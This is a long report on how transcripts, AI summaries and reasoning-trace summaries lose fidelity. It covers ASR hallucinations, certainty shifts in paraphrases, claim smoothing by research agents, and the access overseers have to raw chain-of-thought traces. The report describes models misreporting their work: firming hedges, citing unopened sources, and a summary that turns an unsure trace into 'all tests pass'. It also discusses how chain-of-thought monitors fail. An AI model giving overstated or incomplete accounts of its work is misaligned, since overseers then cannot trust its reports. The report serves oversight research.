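Word error rate cannot be calculated for a recording without speech, because the correct transcript is empty and N is zero. Researchers instead count how often a recognizer writes anything. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 did so for 40.3% of the sounds in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 87% for the same model on a different set of sounds. The gap suggests that these figures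 depend heavily on which noises a tester plays, so neither can serve as a general failure rate.

Newer recognizers built around language models have the same fault. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four of them, from the Qwen, FunASR and Seed families, produced text for between 25% and 36% of files containing only noise. The problem looks treatable, though. The paper's own system, trained to register how uncertain the signal is, produced text for only 4.5% of the files. Aparin and colleagues cut Whisper's rate from 87% to 27% by adjusting its internal activity while it ran, which slightly reduced its accuracy on real speech.

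In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) looked for invented text in transcripts of real company earnings calls rather than noise files, which are an artificial test. They ran seven recognizers, including four versions of Whisper and three NVIDIA models, and selected the clips on which the transcripts disagreed most. Paid annotators marked any text that matched no sound in the audio. Each recognizer invented text in between 21% and 44% of the 3,611 clips. Because the researchers chose hard clips, these rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, but they do show that it can happen with real speech.

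Most inventions were short. On average, each recognizer's ten most common phrases made up 55% of its inventions. "Okay", "yeah" and "thank you" were in the top ten for all seven systems, and "yes" was for six. An invented "yes" matters little in an earnings call, but after a detective's question it could be taken as a confession. Words like these were also among the kinds that Liesenfeld and colleagues found missing, so a reader can't trust the presence or absence of a one-word answer without listening to the recording.

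Barański and colleagues found invented text even in transcripts of clips with a word error rate as low as 6.25%. Automatic detectors don't yet solve the problem. The best one they tested on Whisper large-v3 flagged 58.5% of the transcripts that contained invented text, and 46% of its alarms were false. Two language models did worse, even though they were given the correct transcript.

To study why a transcript can stop reflecting the audio, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) bypassed parts of the encoder in two recognizers with a different design from Whisper's (*The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*). Skipping a middle layer made little difference, but skipping the last one changed the output on nearly every utterance. The link between audio and text thus seems to depend on a single late stage. They present a failure at that stage as a precondition for invented speech and do not claim to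 fully explain how such speech arises.

### Clean and marked transcripts as input for AI

Many transcripts now go to another model that translates them or answers questions about them. Kumar and colleagues offer the best recent evidence for removing disfluencies from these transcripts first. Speech recognizers do not reliably remove them. In podcasts and interviews in the three Indian languages, about 30% of the sentences that two strong recognizers produced still contained a disfluency.

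Two small language models, a Llama and a Qwen with three billion parameters each, were given fluent and disfluent versions of the same sentences, with 100 questions per language. Native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 5. Answers to the fluent text scored higher in every comparison, by 0.42 to 0.66 points. Disfluent input also lowered translation scores by 2.0 to 4.7 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a 100-point scale.

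The direction is consistent, but the result may not carry over to the best current models, which are far larger. These two scored poorly even on fluent text, averaging between 1.6 and 2.8 out of 5. The benefit also depends on the question. A model asked when a meeting starts will do better with "at two" than with "at three, uh, no, two", but it needs the longer version if asked whether the speaker changed his mind. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that some self-corrections help comprehension.

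Some speakers also want their transcripts cleaned up. Mei and colleagues showed six people with aphasia several versions of one halting sentence. The fullest kept every stammer, filler and repetition, and the shortest read "He wanted to, they were having a ball." All six preferred the shortest and felt it best reflected what they had meant to say, though some were open to fuller versions for tracking their progress in speech therapy. Six people is a small group, but their view deserves weight when the transcript is their own message to a friend or a doctor. It deserves less when the transcript is evidence, because other people then need to know both what was said and what the speaker intended.

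If cleaning a transcript removes information, putting it back in words might help a model judge the speaker. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues) tested something close to this in October 2026. Eight models that accept both sound and text had to decide whether a person describing a picture of a kitchen was cognitively healthy or impaired. The models received each recording with either a clean transcript or one that included fillers, word fragments, and notes such as "(pause 2.5s)" and "[self-correction]", with a short key explaining the notes.

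Marking hesitations in the transcripts barely helped the models classify speakers. Zhao and colleagues scored each model by averaging the shares of healthy and impaired speakers it classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. For seven models, the marks changed this score by at most 0.03, and none of the changes was statistically significant. For the eighth, Qwen2.5-Omni, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.58. It classified about half of the 107 speakers as impaired when given clean transcripts, but only a tenth when hesitations were marked.

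This result is disappointing for anyone hoping that plain-word marks will make a model read a transcript as an expert would. It is weaker evidence against the marks themselves, because the models also had the audio, so the marks mostly repeated information they already had. Zhao and colleagues did not test marked transcripts without audio. Two of the eight models also scored close to chance whatever input they received. People who study or treat speech problems may use the marks better. For now, it makes sense to keep a marked transcript and to make a clean copy for any model that works better with one when tested on the actual task.

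### Settings that change the record

Products now leave much of this to the user. Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2, for example, has a "verbatim" setting that keeps fillers and false starts and a "clean" one that removes fillers. Defaults vary between products. In the tests by Mei and colleagues, most services removed fillers unasked while Amazon's kept them, and Whisper sometimes removed repeated words. The main choices have these effects:

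| Setting | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Keep fillers and false starts | Hesitations and abandoned words stay, though the recognizer may still miss some | A halting answer looks fluent |
| Word timestamps | A reader can find each word in the audio and measure the gaps | Pauses disappear |
| Speaker labels | The text shows who spoke, but a short reply may land in the wrong turn | The reader has to guess the speaker from the content |
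| Confidence marks | The reader sees some of the doubtful passages | Every word looks equally certain |
| Language-model clean-up | Grammar improves, but corrections may go and broken sentences may acquire endings | The text is harder to read but closer to the recognizer's output |
| Skipping of silent stretches | The recognizer has fewer chances to invent speech, but quiet replies may vanish | Long pauses may fill with invented words |
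| List of expected names and terms | Listed names come out right more often, but one may replace a similar-sounding name | Unusual names are more often wrong |

If an investigating officer adds the main suspect's name to the name list, the software becomes more likely to write that name when a witness mumbles a similar one. Anyone who uses such a list should keep it with the transcript.

Timestamps are the easiest way to restore pauses. If one word ends at 14.2 seconds and the next begins at 19.7, the gap is 5.5 seconds. *Reading between the Lines* (2026), which assesses dementia and depression from German clinical interviews, rounds each gap to the nearest second and inserts it in parentheses. *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description* (2026) labels pauses as short (one to three seconds), medium (three to five) or long (more than five). If the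 software removes an "um" or misses a quiet "no", the gap where the word was also looks like a pause, so timestamps work best when the software is set to transcribe fillers.

Confidence scores don't reliably show where a transcript is wrong. Three of the systems that Liesenfeld and colleagues tested supplied scores, which were lower for short replies and overlapping talk, where words tend to go missing. But a recognizer scores only the words it writes, so a missing reply gets no score. Kocharov and colleagues consider current scores too unreliable to use alone. They combined them with other signs, such as how much a small and a large version of Whisper disagreed, to train a filter that picks out trustworthy utterances. The filter cut the average word error rate on their noisy recordings from 51% to 16%, but it kept only 30% of the speech. A researcher counting common words can discard the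 rest, but a court would have to keep it and could use such a filter to decide which passages a person should check first.

Disagreements between two speech recognizers are a good guide to which parts of a recording to listen to. Agreement is weaker evidence that the transcript is accurate, since the systems that Barański and colleagues tested tended to invent the same phrases.

The price of machine transcription is no longer much of an obstacle to keeping a fuller version. Microsoft's introductory price is ten cents per hour of audio, so transcribing an hour-long interview with both settings would cost twenty cents. Paying someone to check the transcript costs far more. In a study cited by Stoykova and colleagues, an experienced transcriber needed about 11 minutes to type up a three-minute recording and between 3.5 and 6.5 minutes to correct Whisper's version. At that pace, correcting an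 hour-long interview would take between 70 and 130 minutes.

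## Rewriting and summarizing without changing how certain a statement sounds

Transcripts are too long for most readers, so someone usually asks a language model to shorten or simplify them. Suppose an accurate transcript reads "The fire may have started near the charger," and the model writes "The fire started near the charger." The model has turned a possibility into a finding, but a check for made-up facts might well pass the sentence because it contains no invented person, place or event. This is a certainty shift, meaning that a statement sounds more or less certain in the derived record than in the source record.

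### Four kinds of loss

Dropping a hedge is only one way to make a summary sound more certain than its source. These invented examples are set in an inquiry into a warehouse fire.

| Loss | Source record | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | "The fire may have started near the charger." | The fire started near the charger. |
| Lost attribution | "The tenant told us the alarm was off." | The alarm was off. |
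| Merged disagreement | "Two firefighters found the back door locked. A third says he opened it." | Firefighters found the back door locked. |
| Omitted exception | "The sprinklers worked in every room except the battery store." | The sprinklers worked. |

The tenant may be right about the alarm, but he may also want to blame the landlord, and a reader of the summary can't take that into account. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a classification of errors in summaries of conversations, calls this fault "viewpoint distortion". The classification also covers questions that turn into statements, as happened to Smith's question about a lawyer.

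Merged disagreement is harder to spot, because the summary may still match part of the source. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives an example from a set of articles about a drug recall. In one article, the company blamed an outside supplier for an impurity. In another, government investigators traced the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio. A language model's summary of the articles linked the impurity to the supplier without saying that this claim came from the company, and it left out the plant. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) warns that summaries of conflicting opinions tend to weaken minority views and suggest a consensus that does not exist.

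An omitted exception can be the most important fact in the record. If a fire began in the battery store, and that was the only room where the sprinklers failed, investigators need to know about the failure. A summary that omits it would lead them to think that all the sprinklers worked.

Negative findings need similar care. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5 sometimes confused evidence that a treatment does not work with a lack of evidence either way. Rewriting "we found no sign of arson" as "there was no arson" would be the same mistake, especially if nobody had looked for signs of it.

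### Measuring certainty shifts

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models change the certainty of a sentence when they rewrite it. The study used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they expressed uncertainty. Five models paraphrased all the sentences. They also rewrote the scientific ones in the style of a New York Times journalist and the X-ray ones in plain language for a patient.

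Let c(x) be how certain a text x sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model turns an original sentence x₀ into a new sentence x₁, the difference in certainty is

δ = c(x₁) − c(x₀)

A positive δ means that the new sentence sounds more certain, and a negative δ that it sounds less certain. Certainty distortion (CD) is the share of sentence pairs in which the certainty changed at all:

CD = (number of pairs with δ ≠ 0) / (number of pairs)

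CD therefore shows how often certainty changes, but not by how much.

Scoring each sentence separately proved unreliable, so Belem and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two sentences without being told which was the original. It rated which sentence was more confident on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. It rated each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because models can favor a text because of its position. If the two ratings picked different sentences as more confident, the researchers counted no shift.

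The table gives the percentage of sentences whose certainty changed.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
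| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

The Claude, Gemini and Qwen models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, on both the science and the X-rays. GPT-5.4 nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it on the X-ray sentences but showed little bias on the science. Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often on the science and lowered it more often on the X-rays, so the bias toward raising certainty is common but not universal.

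The models did worst on the least certain sentences. In the least certain quarter of the scientific sentences, four of the five models each made 50% to 75% of the sentences sound more certain. Gemini, for example, changed "may be" to "is" in a claim that happiness after a birth may be strongest the first time. In an X-ray report, a heart that "appears top normal in size", meaning at the upper limit of normal, became a heart of normal size.

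Shortening explains part of this, since hedges take up space. But several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of news rewrites that were within one word of the original length. Replacing "show" with "prove", for example, makes a sentence firmer without removing any words. Imitating journalists doesn't fully explain it either. By the same measure, published news sentences about these findings differed in certainty from the originals in 23.9% of cases, about half the best model's rate. That comparison is rough, because the journalists had other information and different aims.

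### What disagreement between readers means for a standard

These rates depend on the model that judged the sentences, so Belem and colleagues checked it against people. They asked participants to compare pairs from the science tasks, 240 in all, and kept the answers of 129 people after excluding nine others for poor-quality responses. The model matched the average human judgment better than a typical person did. Its answers correlated with that average at 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement, while a typical person's answers correlated with the average of the others at 0.34.

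That is a modest standard, because the people often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Most of the shifts were also slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs that the judge called clearly different, the rate for news rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Some of the slight shifts may be false alarms. In an early test, the judge reported a shift in 13 of 100 pairs written to sound equally certain. It correctly identified 99 of 100 deliberate decreases and 91 of 100 deliberate increases. The 30% to 49% averages are therefore best read as the share of rewrites worth checking, and far fewer would plainly mislead a reader.

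A fidelity standard can require a summary to keep words such as "may", "the tenant told us" and "except the battery store", which any checker can look for. It can't simply require the summary to sound as certain as its source, because two careful checkers would often disagree about whether it did. People agree more when the hedging has obviously changed. In one study, three of the researchers labelled 150 pairs of sentences. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was about 0.74 where someone had deliberately raised or lowered the certainty, but only 0.22 where the two sentences were meant to match. For changes of tone that no single word explains, several people should compare the texts, and only a clear shift should count as a fault.

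*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes a useful checklist question on whether a summary presents suggestions, possibilities, tentative plans or open issues as decisions or facts. The wording of a checklist matters a good deal. Another item, on invented claims, originally accepted claims supported by a reasonable reading of the conversation. After a revision required each claim to follow clearly from the conversation, the share of faithful summaries that passed the checklist fell from 78.4% to 54.9%.

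### Repeated paraphrase

Many records go through more than one rewrite. A hospital might turn a transcript into a draft note, the note into a referral letter and the letter into a summary for the patient. Belem and colleagues simulated such a chain by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times, and compared each version with the original sentence.

Most of the change in the scientific sentences came in the first round, but increases in certainty accumulated in the X-ray sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Decreases in certainty stayed about as common throughout, so later rewrites did not restore the lost doubt.

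One report began with "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). In later versions, this became "may be present" and finally "are present". A checker who compares each version only with the one before it might approve a change as small as "could be" to "may be". Checkers should therefore compare the last version with the source.

The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per hundred words as the scientific ones, so there was more doubt for the models to remove. Belem and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but have not shown that it is the cause. They also did not test people on the same chain, so the experiment does not show whether a series of human editors would do better.

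### Instructions, settings and model size

To reduce shifts in certainty, Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the science prompts: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. Together, these reduced the rate of shifts from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common.

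That balance would help a researcher who averages results over thousands of sentences, but it does little for a judge reading a single statement. About 40% of the rewrites still changed, and she can't tell whether hers did or in which direction.

Setting a model's temperature to zero, another possible remedy, increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by making more sentences sound firmer. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. This makes the output more repeatable, so errors can recur more consistently too.

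Larger models still had this problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the news rewrites, compared with 74.8% for Haiku. GPT-5.4 changed it in 46.1%, slightly more than its nano version.

It is still unclear why models strengthen claims. Belem and colleagues tested whether models are more likely to strengthen claims they already treat as true and found no meaningful link. They suggest that models may have learned the confident style of science journalism, or that training on human ratings may reward answers that sound decisive. If ratings are the cause, developers could penalize changes in certainty during training, though Belem and colleagues did not try this.

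### Broader conclusions in summaries of research

A summary can also overstate a finding by applying it to more people or situations than the study covered. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles they summarized. They looked for three changes:

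- A result about particular patients becomes a general statement, such as "the drug helps patients". Linguists call such a statement a generic.
- A result in the past tense moves into the present.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

For instance, one abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of one type. In ChatGPT's summary, coffee "does not" significantly increase them. In another case, a trial found that two doses of a diabetes drug worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. Llama 3.3's summary left out the doses and the time limit and described the drug as an effective and safe treatment for them.

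Overall, the odds of a generalized conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries by medical experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but the odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. People can therefore summarize without overgeneralizing, at least when they know the subject and write for colleagues, though a university press office might do worse.

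Asking models for accuracy often led to more summaries with generalized conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee tried a plain request, a request to work "step by step", and an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many of the summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a generalized conclusion, compared with 20% of the abstracts themselves.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
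|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Across the models, the instruction to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The step-by-step request made no significant difference overall. A temperature of zero cut the odds by 76% compared with 0.7, the opposite of the effect Belem and colleagues found. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so both results may be right. But neither a low temperature nor a general request for accuracy is a dependable safeguard until someone has tested it on the model and task in question.

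Peters and Chin-Yee judged whether the original text made the broader claims, not whether the evidence supported them. That is the right test for a record that others will rely on, because the summarizer has no authority to extend the finding. One reasonable objection is that the test is too strict, since changing "was associated" to "is associated" is ordinary English and would rarely mislead a doctor, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some generalizations are justified. However, in *Generics in science communication* (2025), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generics differently, so readers may take a broad sentence in different ways.

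### Research reports by newer models

The newest models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, but later studies show that the problem persists. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett tested seven systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (October 2026). They call it "smoothing" when a system draws a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies.

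The method extracts each report's main conclusions. One AI agent then searches the cited documents for support, and another searches them for qualifications and contradictions. A model compares each conclusion with both sets of evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more counts as material smoothing.

On one set of research questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more was about 27% for GPT 5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT 5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The true rates are probably lower, because a person who rescored a sample agreed that the smoothing was material in only 62% of the cases the model had flagged. The fault was especially common in conclusions on questions about which of two approaches was better, perhaps because such questions push the writer to pick a winner.

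The agents often relied on short search excerpts instead of reading the documents they cited. Luna opened only 19% of these documents and Sonnet 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and instructed them to match each claim to its evidence. Material smoothing fell from 29% to 12% of conclusions for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Providing only the documents or only the instructions reduced it much less. This makes sense because a model can't preserve a qualification it has never seen, and may leave one out even after seeing it.

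Models can also make a firm conclusion sound doubtful. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) asked six leading systems whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted papers that appeared after the models' training, so the right answer was no. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it answered no for 98% of them. Only 8% of its ordinary answers made this clear. In most of the others, it stated that the question was open but described earlier work as having already answered most of it.

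Some of that hedging may be fair, since related work usually exists. But the models also exaggerated what the related papers showed. In 34 of the 43 cases where they described a paper as nearly answering the question, a separate check found that the paper did not. A model can therefore hedge its own conclusion too much while overstating its sources' findings in the same answer.

Zyskind also compared 22 models that all received the same papers. The more capable models judged more accurately whether a question was open, but their ordinary answers differed more from those judgments. Overseers therefore can't assume that the next model will close this gap.

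### Why people still need summaries

Summaries are still worth using despite these problems. When a record is as long as the agent run that Pilditch and colleagues examined, the usual alternative to an AI summary is that nobody reads anything. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites several studies in which people preferred summaries by language models to human ones and found fewer invented facts in them. It cautions that models used as judges may rate writing like their own more highly.

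Those findings are compatible with the ones on certainty, because a summary can be clear, pleasant to read and free of invented claims but still omit every "may" in its source. Readers may even prefer such a summary, since a page without qualifications is easier to follow.

How much harm a summary does by changing how certain a statement sounds depends on how the reader uses it. Someone who uses summaries to decide which interviews to read in full can tolerate some errors, because she will see the originals of the ones she picks. But she will pick badly if the summaries leave out signs of doubt, since uncertain and contradictory passages most need a second look. Someone who decides a case on the summary alone has no later chance to notice its errors, and neither does an overseer who sees only a summary of a model's reasoning.

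### Safeguards

A better summary of the warehouse inquiry might look like this:

> The inspector said the fire "may have started near the charger" (inspector, 10:14). The tenant said the alarm was off (tenant, 03:20). Two firefighters found the back door locked, but a third says he opened it (crew, 02:30 and 05:12). The inspector said the sprinklers worked "in every room except the battery store" (inspector, 11:40). This summary leaves out the tenant's account of his insurance (tenant, 14:05 to 19:30).

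The most dependable safeguard is to quote hedged statements word for word when a decision may depend on them. A simple program can check that the quoted words appear in the source, so nobody has to judge how certain a paraphrase sounds. The quotation should cover the whole claim, because a model could accurately quote "started near the charger" and leave out "may have". Routine facts can stay in the summarizer's own words, since quoting everything would defeat the purpose of a summary.

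Summaries should keep numbers as numbers for the same reason. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) had nine models, most of them small, choose phrases such as "very likely" to describe numerical predictions. The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same prediction again, but the phrases did not match the numbers well, especially when describing how uncertain a prediction was. If an expert put the chance of an electrical fault at 70%, the summary should give that figure.

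Each claim also needs a link to the passage that supports it. A link to a whole document is too vague, as the agents that cited unopened pages show. In the recall example from *Attributable by Construction*, the model cited several paragraphs of one article, but the article did not contain all the model's claims. The paper proposes a system that links each claim to the exact words in every source that supports it, and marks pairs of claims that contradict each other.

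Even an exact link shows only that a claim has some support. A link to the two firefighters who found the door locked would be correct but leave out the third. *Where did you get that?* (2025), a study of source links in summaries, has checkers record separately whether a linked sentence supports a claim and whether it refutes it, since one sentence can do both. Someone should also search the rest of the source for evidence against each important claim, as one of the agents in the smoothing study did. When Singha Roy and colleagues had a model revise its report using the evidence their two agents had collected, the report's score on an expert checklist rose at least as much as when the model had the full documents. The collected evidence was only a tenth to a fifth as long as the documents.

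A list of omissions is harder to trust if the summarizer writes it from memory, because a model that overlooked the battery store would probably overlook it again. A program can instead list every source passage that no claim in the summary links to, and a person can skim that list for anything important. A long record will produce a long list, so the program should put passages with words such as "except", "but" and "not sure" at the top.

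The summarizer should work from the source record, or from a checked transcript of it, and never from another summary. When the source is too long for a model to process at once, the only practical method is to summarize it in parts and combine the results. The combined summary should then link back to the source, and the register of versions should show the intermediate step.

Finally, a separate check can catch many of the errors in a first draft. In one of Zyskind's tests, models wrongly described papers as near matches to a research question 138 times. When the same models checked those papers one at a time, with the full text where it was available, they rejected 120 of the 138 claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. Zyskind then used a fixed template to build each answer from the model's own yes-or-no judgment and its checks of the papers. This raised the share of GPT-6 Astra's answers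 clearly stating that a question was open, from 8% to 95%. Asking the models to begin with their judgment helped much less, because their descriptions of earlier work then made that judgment unclear.

Adding outside information is less promising. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), Williams scored 1,800 AI summaries of clinical trials and found that unsupported claims were the main fault. Giving the models related material from a medical database improved the automatic faithfulness score by only 0.013. An overseer with limited time would probably do better to check the summary against its own source.

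## Recording a model's reasoning

The companies that run the leading models don't release their reasoning traces, so readers usually can't check a reasoning summary against the trace as they could check an interview summary against a transcript. Even a complete trace may not show accurately how the model reached its answer. An overseer therefore has to ask both how well the summary matches the trace and how well the trace reflects the model's reasoning.

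### Four tiers of access

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts what an overseer might see into four access tiers, starting with the one closest to the model's computation. "Chain of thought" is another name for a reasoning trace. The examples here are invented.

| Tier | What the overseer sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
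| I. Internal computation | The numbers, called activations, that the network computes as it processes each token | A long list of numbers |
| II. Raw reasoning trace | The text the model generates before its answer | "Tests pass now, not sure why. Maybe the cache hid the failure." |
| III. Processed reasoning trace | A summarized, filtered or compressed version of that text | "Fixed the bug and checked the tests." |
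| IV. User-facing explanation | The explanation in an interface or report | "The bug is fixed and all tests pass." |

Li, Ma and colleagues argue that each step down the table can lose information or add distortions. A provider that summarizes a trace may remove the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a reader needs to judge the model's confidence. The summary may also add unsupported claims or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

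They did not measure any of this. Their experiments cover only activations and raw traces from models that anyone can download and run, and they leave providers' summaries to future work. The argument is plausible, since models often drop hedges when they rewrite other kinds of text. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) compared examples of summaries with the original traces. The summaries were far shorter, and some turned a tentative recollection into a definite value or a check into a derivation, but we can't tell from these examples how often this happens.

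### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show

Developers use these companies' models through an API, which lets their software send requests and receive replies. The companies' developer guides describe similar arrangements.

| Company | By default | On request |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No reasoning text on newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 | A summary |
| OpenAI | No reasoning text | A summary, for which some developers must first verify their organization |
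| Google | Only the final output | A summary |

Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no display setting returns the raw trace, and OpenAI does not expose its models' raw traces either. Google's *Gemini thinking* offers "thought summaries", which Google elsewhere describes as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". People who use an app built on one of these companies' models see whatever the app's developer chooses to pass on. An outside evaluator who uses the ordinary API has the same access as any other developer.

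A separate model writes Anthropic's summaries of reasoning, and the model that did the reasoning never receives them, so it cannot correct mistakes. Anthropic says that summarization preserves the key ideas, but it may still omit doubts about them.

Summaries can also look like the reasoning they summarize. OpenAI's guide includes a first-person sample summary for a question about the capital of France, with phrases such as "I'm looking at a straightforward question". The API labels this text as a summary, but if someone pastes it into an incident report without the label, readers will probably take it for the model's own reasoning.

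Anthropic's newer models can also write progress updates between tool calls for the person watching an agent. The developer receives only a summary of each update. One of Anthropic's examples begins, "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token." An engineer can't tell whether the word "confirmed" came from the model or the summarizer. When a developer asks for summaries of everything, the API also provides no way to tell progress updates from reasoning.

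According to the guides, OpenAI reports exactly how many reasoning tokens the model used. Anyone who has to keep a record can use this count to estimate how much of the reasoning a summary leaves out, though not what it leaves out. If a response used 20,000 reasoning tokens and the summary has 400 words, or roughly 530 tokens, the summary is less than 3% as long as the trace.

Anthropic also sends the developer an encrypted copy of the full reasoning so that the model can use it later in the conversation. The developer is not meant to read this copy, but Anthropic's servers can decrypt it. It is a little like the sealed master copy of an English police interview. A developer who keeps it could ask Anthropic to open it in a dispute, although that is not why Anthropic provides it.

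When Anthropic withholds part of the reasoning for safety reasons, the API may return a block marked as redacted. Such a block is better than an ordinary summary in one respect, because it shows the reader where reasoning is missing.

### Why the companies withhold traces, and why evaluators want them

Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for summarizing and does not explain further in its guide. OpenAI cites distillation, which means training another model on a model's output, as a reason for discarding old reasoning when a developer switches to a different model family or organization. The same concern would explain why OpenAI hides traces, but OpenAI does not make that connection in its guide.

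Google gave a different reason when developers complained about an earlier change from raw thoughts to summaries. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that a senior product manager called the change "purely cosmetic". He said that hiding the long text made the Gemini app cleaner and that very few of its users read the thoughts. This is a fair argument about an app but a weak one about oversight, because a record that few people use can still be necessary, as the audio of a police interview was for Judge Berg.

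Distillation is a more serious concern, since a trace shows a competitor how a model works through a problem. This justifies keeping traces from the public, but it is a much weaker reason to keep them from an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement, and companies have sometimes made exceptions. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the evaluation group METR worked from raw traces when it investigated a large group of interacting agents. METR reported that one agent's trace included reasoning about sacrificing its own success to benefit the group. A summary of the task's main steps could easily have left that out.

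Lindsey (2026), who studies what happens inside models (interpretability) at Anthropic, points out in *Interpretability team priorities update* that investigations of this kind often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The final answer alone can be very poor evidence of this. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases in which researchers knew that something had influenced a model's answer. For two open-weight models, Step-3.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, someone who monitored only the answers would have missed more than 90% of these cases. The study recommends flagging any difference between the reasoning trace and the answer as possibly omitted reasoning. If reviewers have only a summary of the trace, that check becomes ambiguous, because the summarizer could have caused the difference.

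In the same study, 11.8% of the influenced cases showed no acknowledgment in either the trace or the answer, so raw traces would not reveal every influence. The study compared traces with answers, not with summaries, and a good summary might have kept many of the acknowledgments.

Raw traces are also hard to read. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of how people look for errors in traces, found them long, repetitive and badly organized. They had particular trouble connecting premises to conclusions when a trace contained self-corrections or branched off. Yet one participant looked for errors in the repetitive passages, which a summarizer would normally cut first, on the theory that repetition shows where a model is struggling.

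A complete record does not guarantee a good judgment either. In one experiment by Li, Ma and colleagues, three OpenAI models acted as a jury on another model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury had the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. For the main model tested, DeepSeek-14B, it chose the right label out of three 42% of the time. Always choosing "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case it accepted a fluent explanation of how embedded null characters could cause an overflow, although the flaw did not exist.

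Li, Ma and colleagues expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to make better monitors. But if a monitor fails, asking the provider for longer or more detailed traces may not help.

### Stating what the evidence supports

To distinguish such problems, Li, Ma and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about a model's reasoning attach a licensing statement, where "licensing" means that the evidence permits a conclusion. The statement lists the property claimed, the access tier and the material examined. It also lists each link between the model and the conclusion, marked as supported by a test, unsupported by a test, or assumed.

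A conclusion is licensed if tests support every link it needs, and not licensed if any link is unsupported. If at least one link is assumed and none is unsupported, the conclusion is conditionally licensed, and the statement should say how someone could test each assumption.

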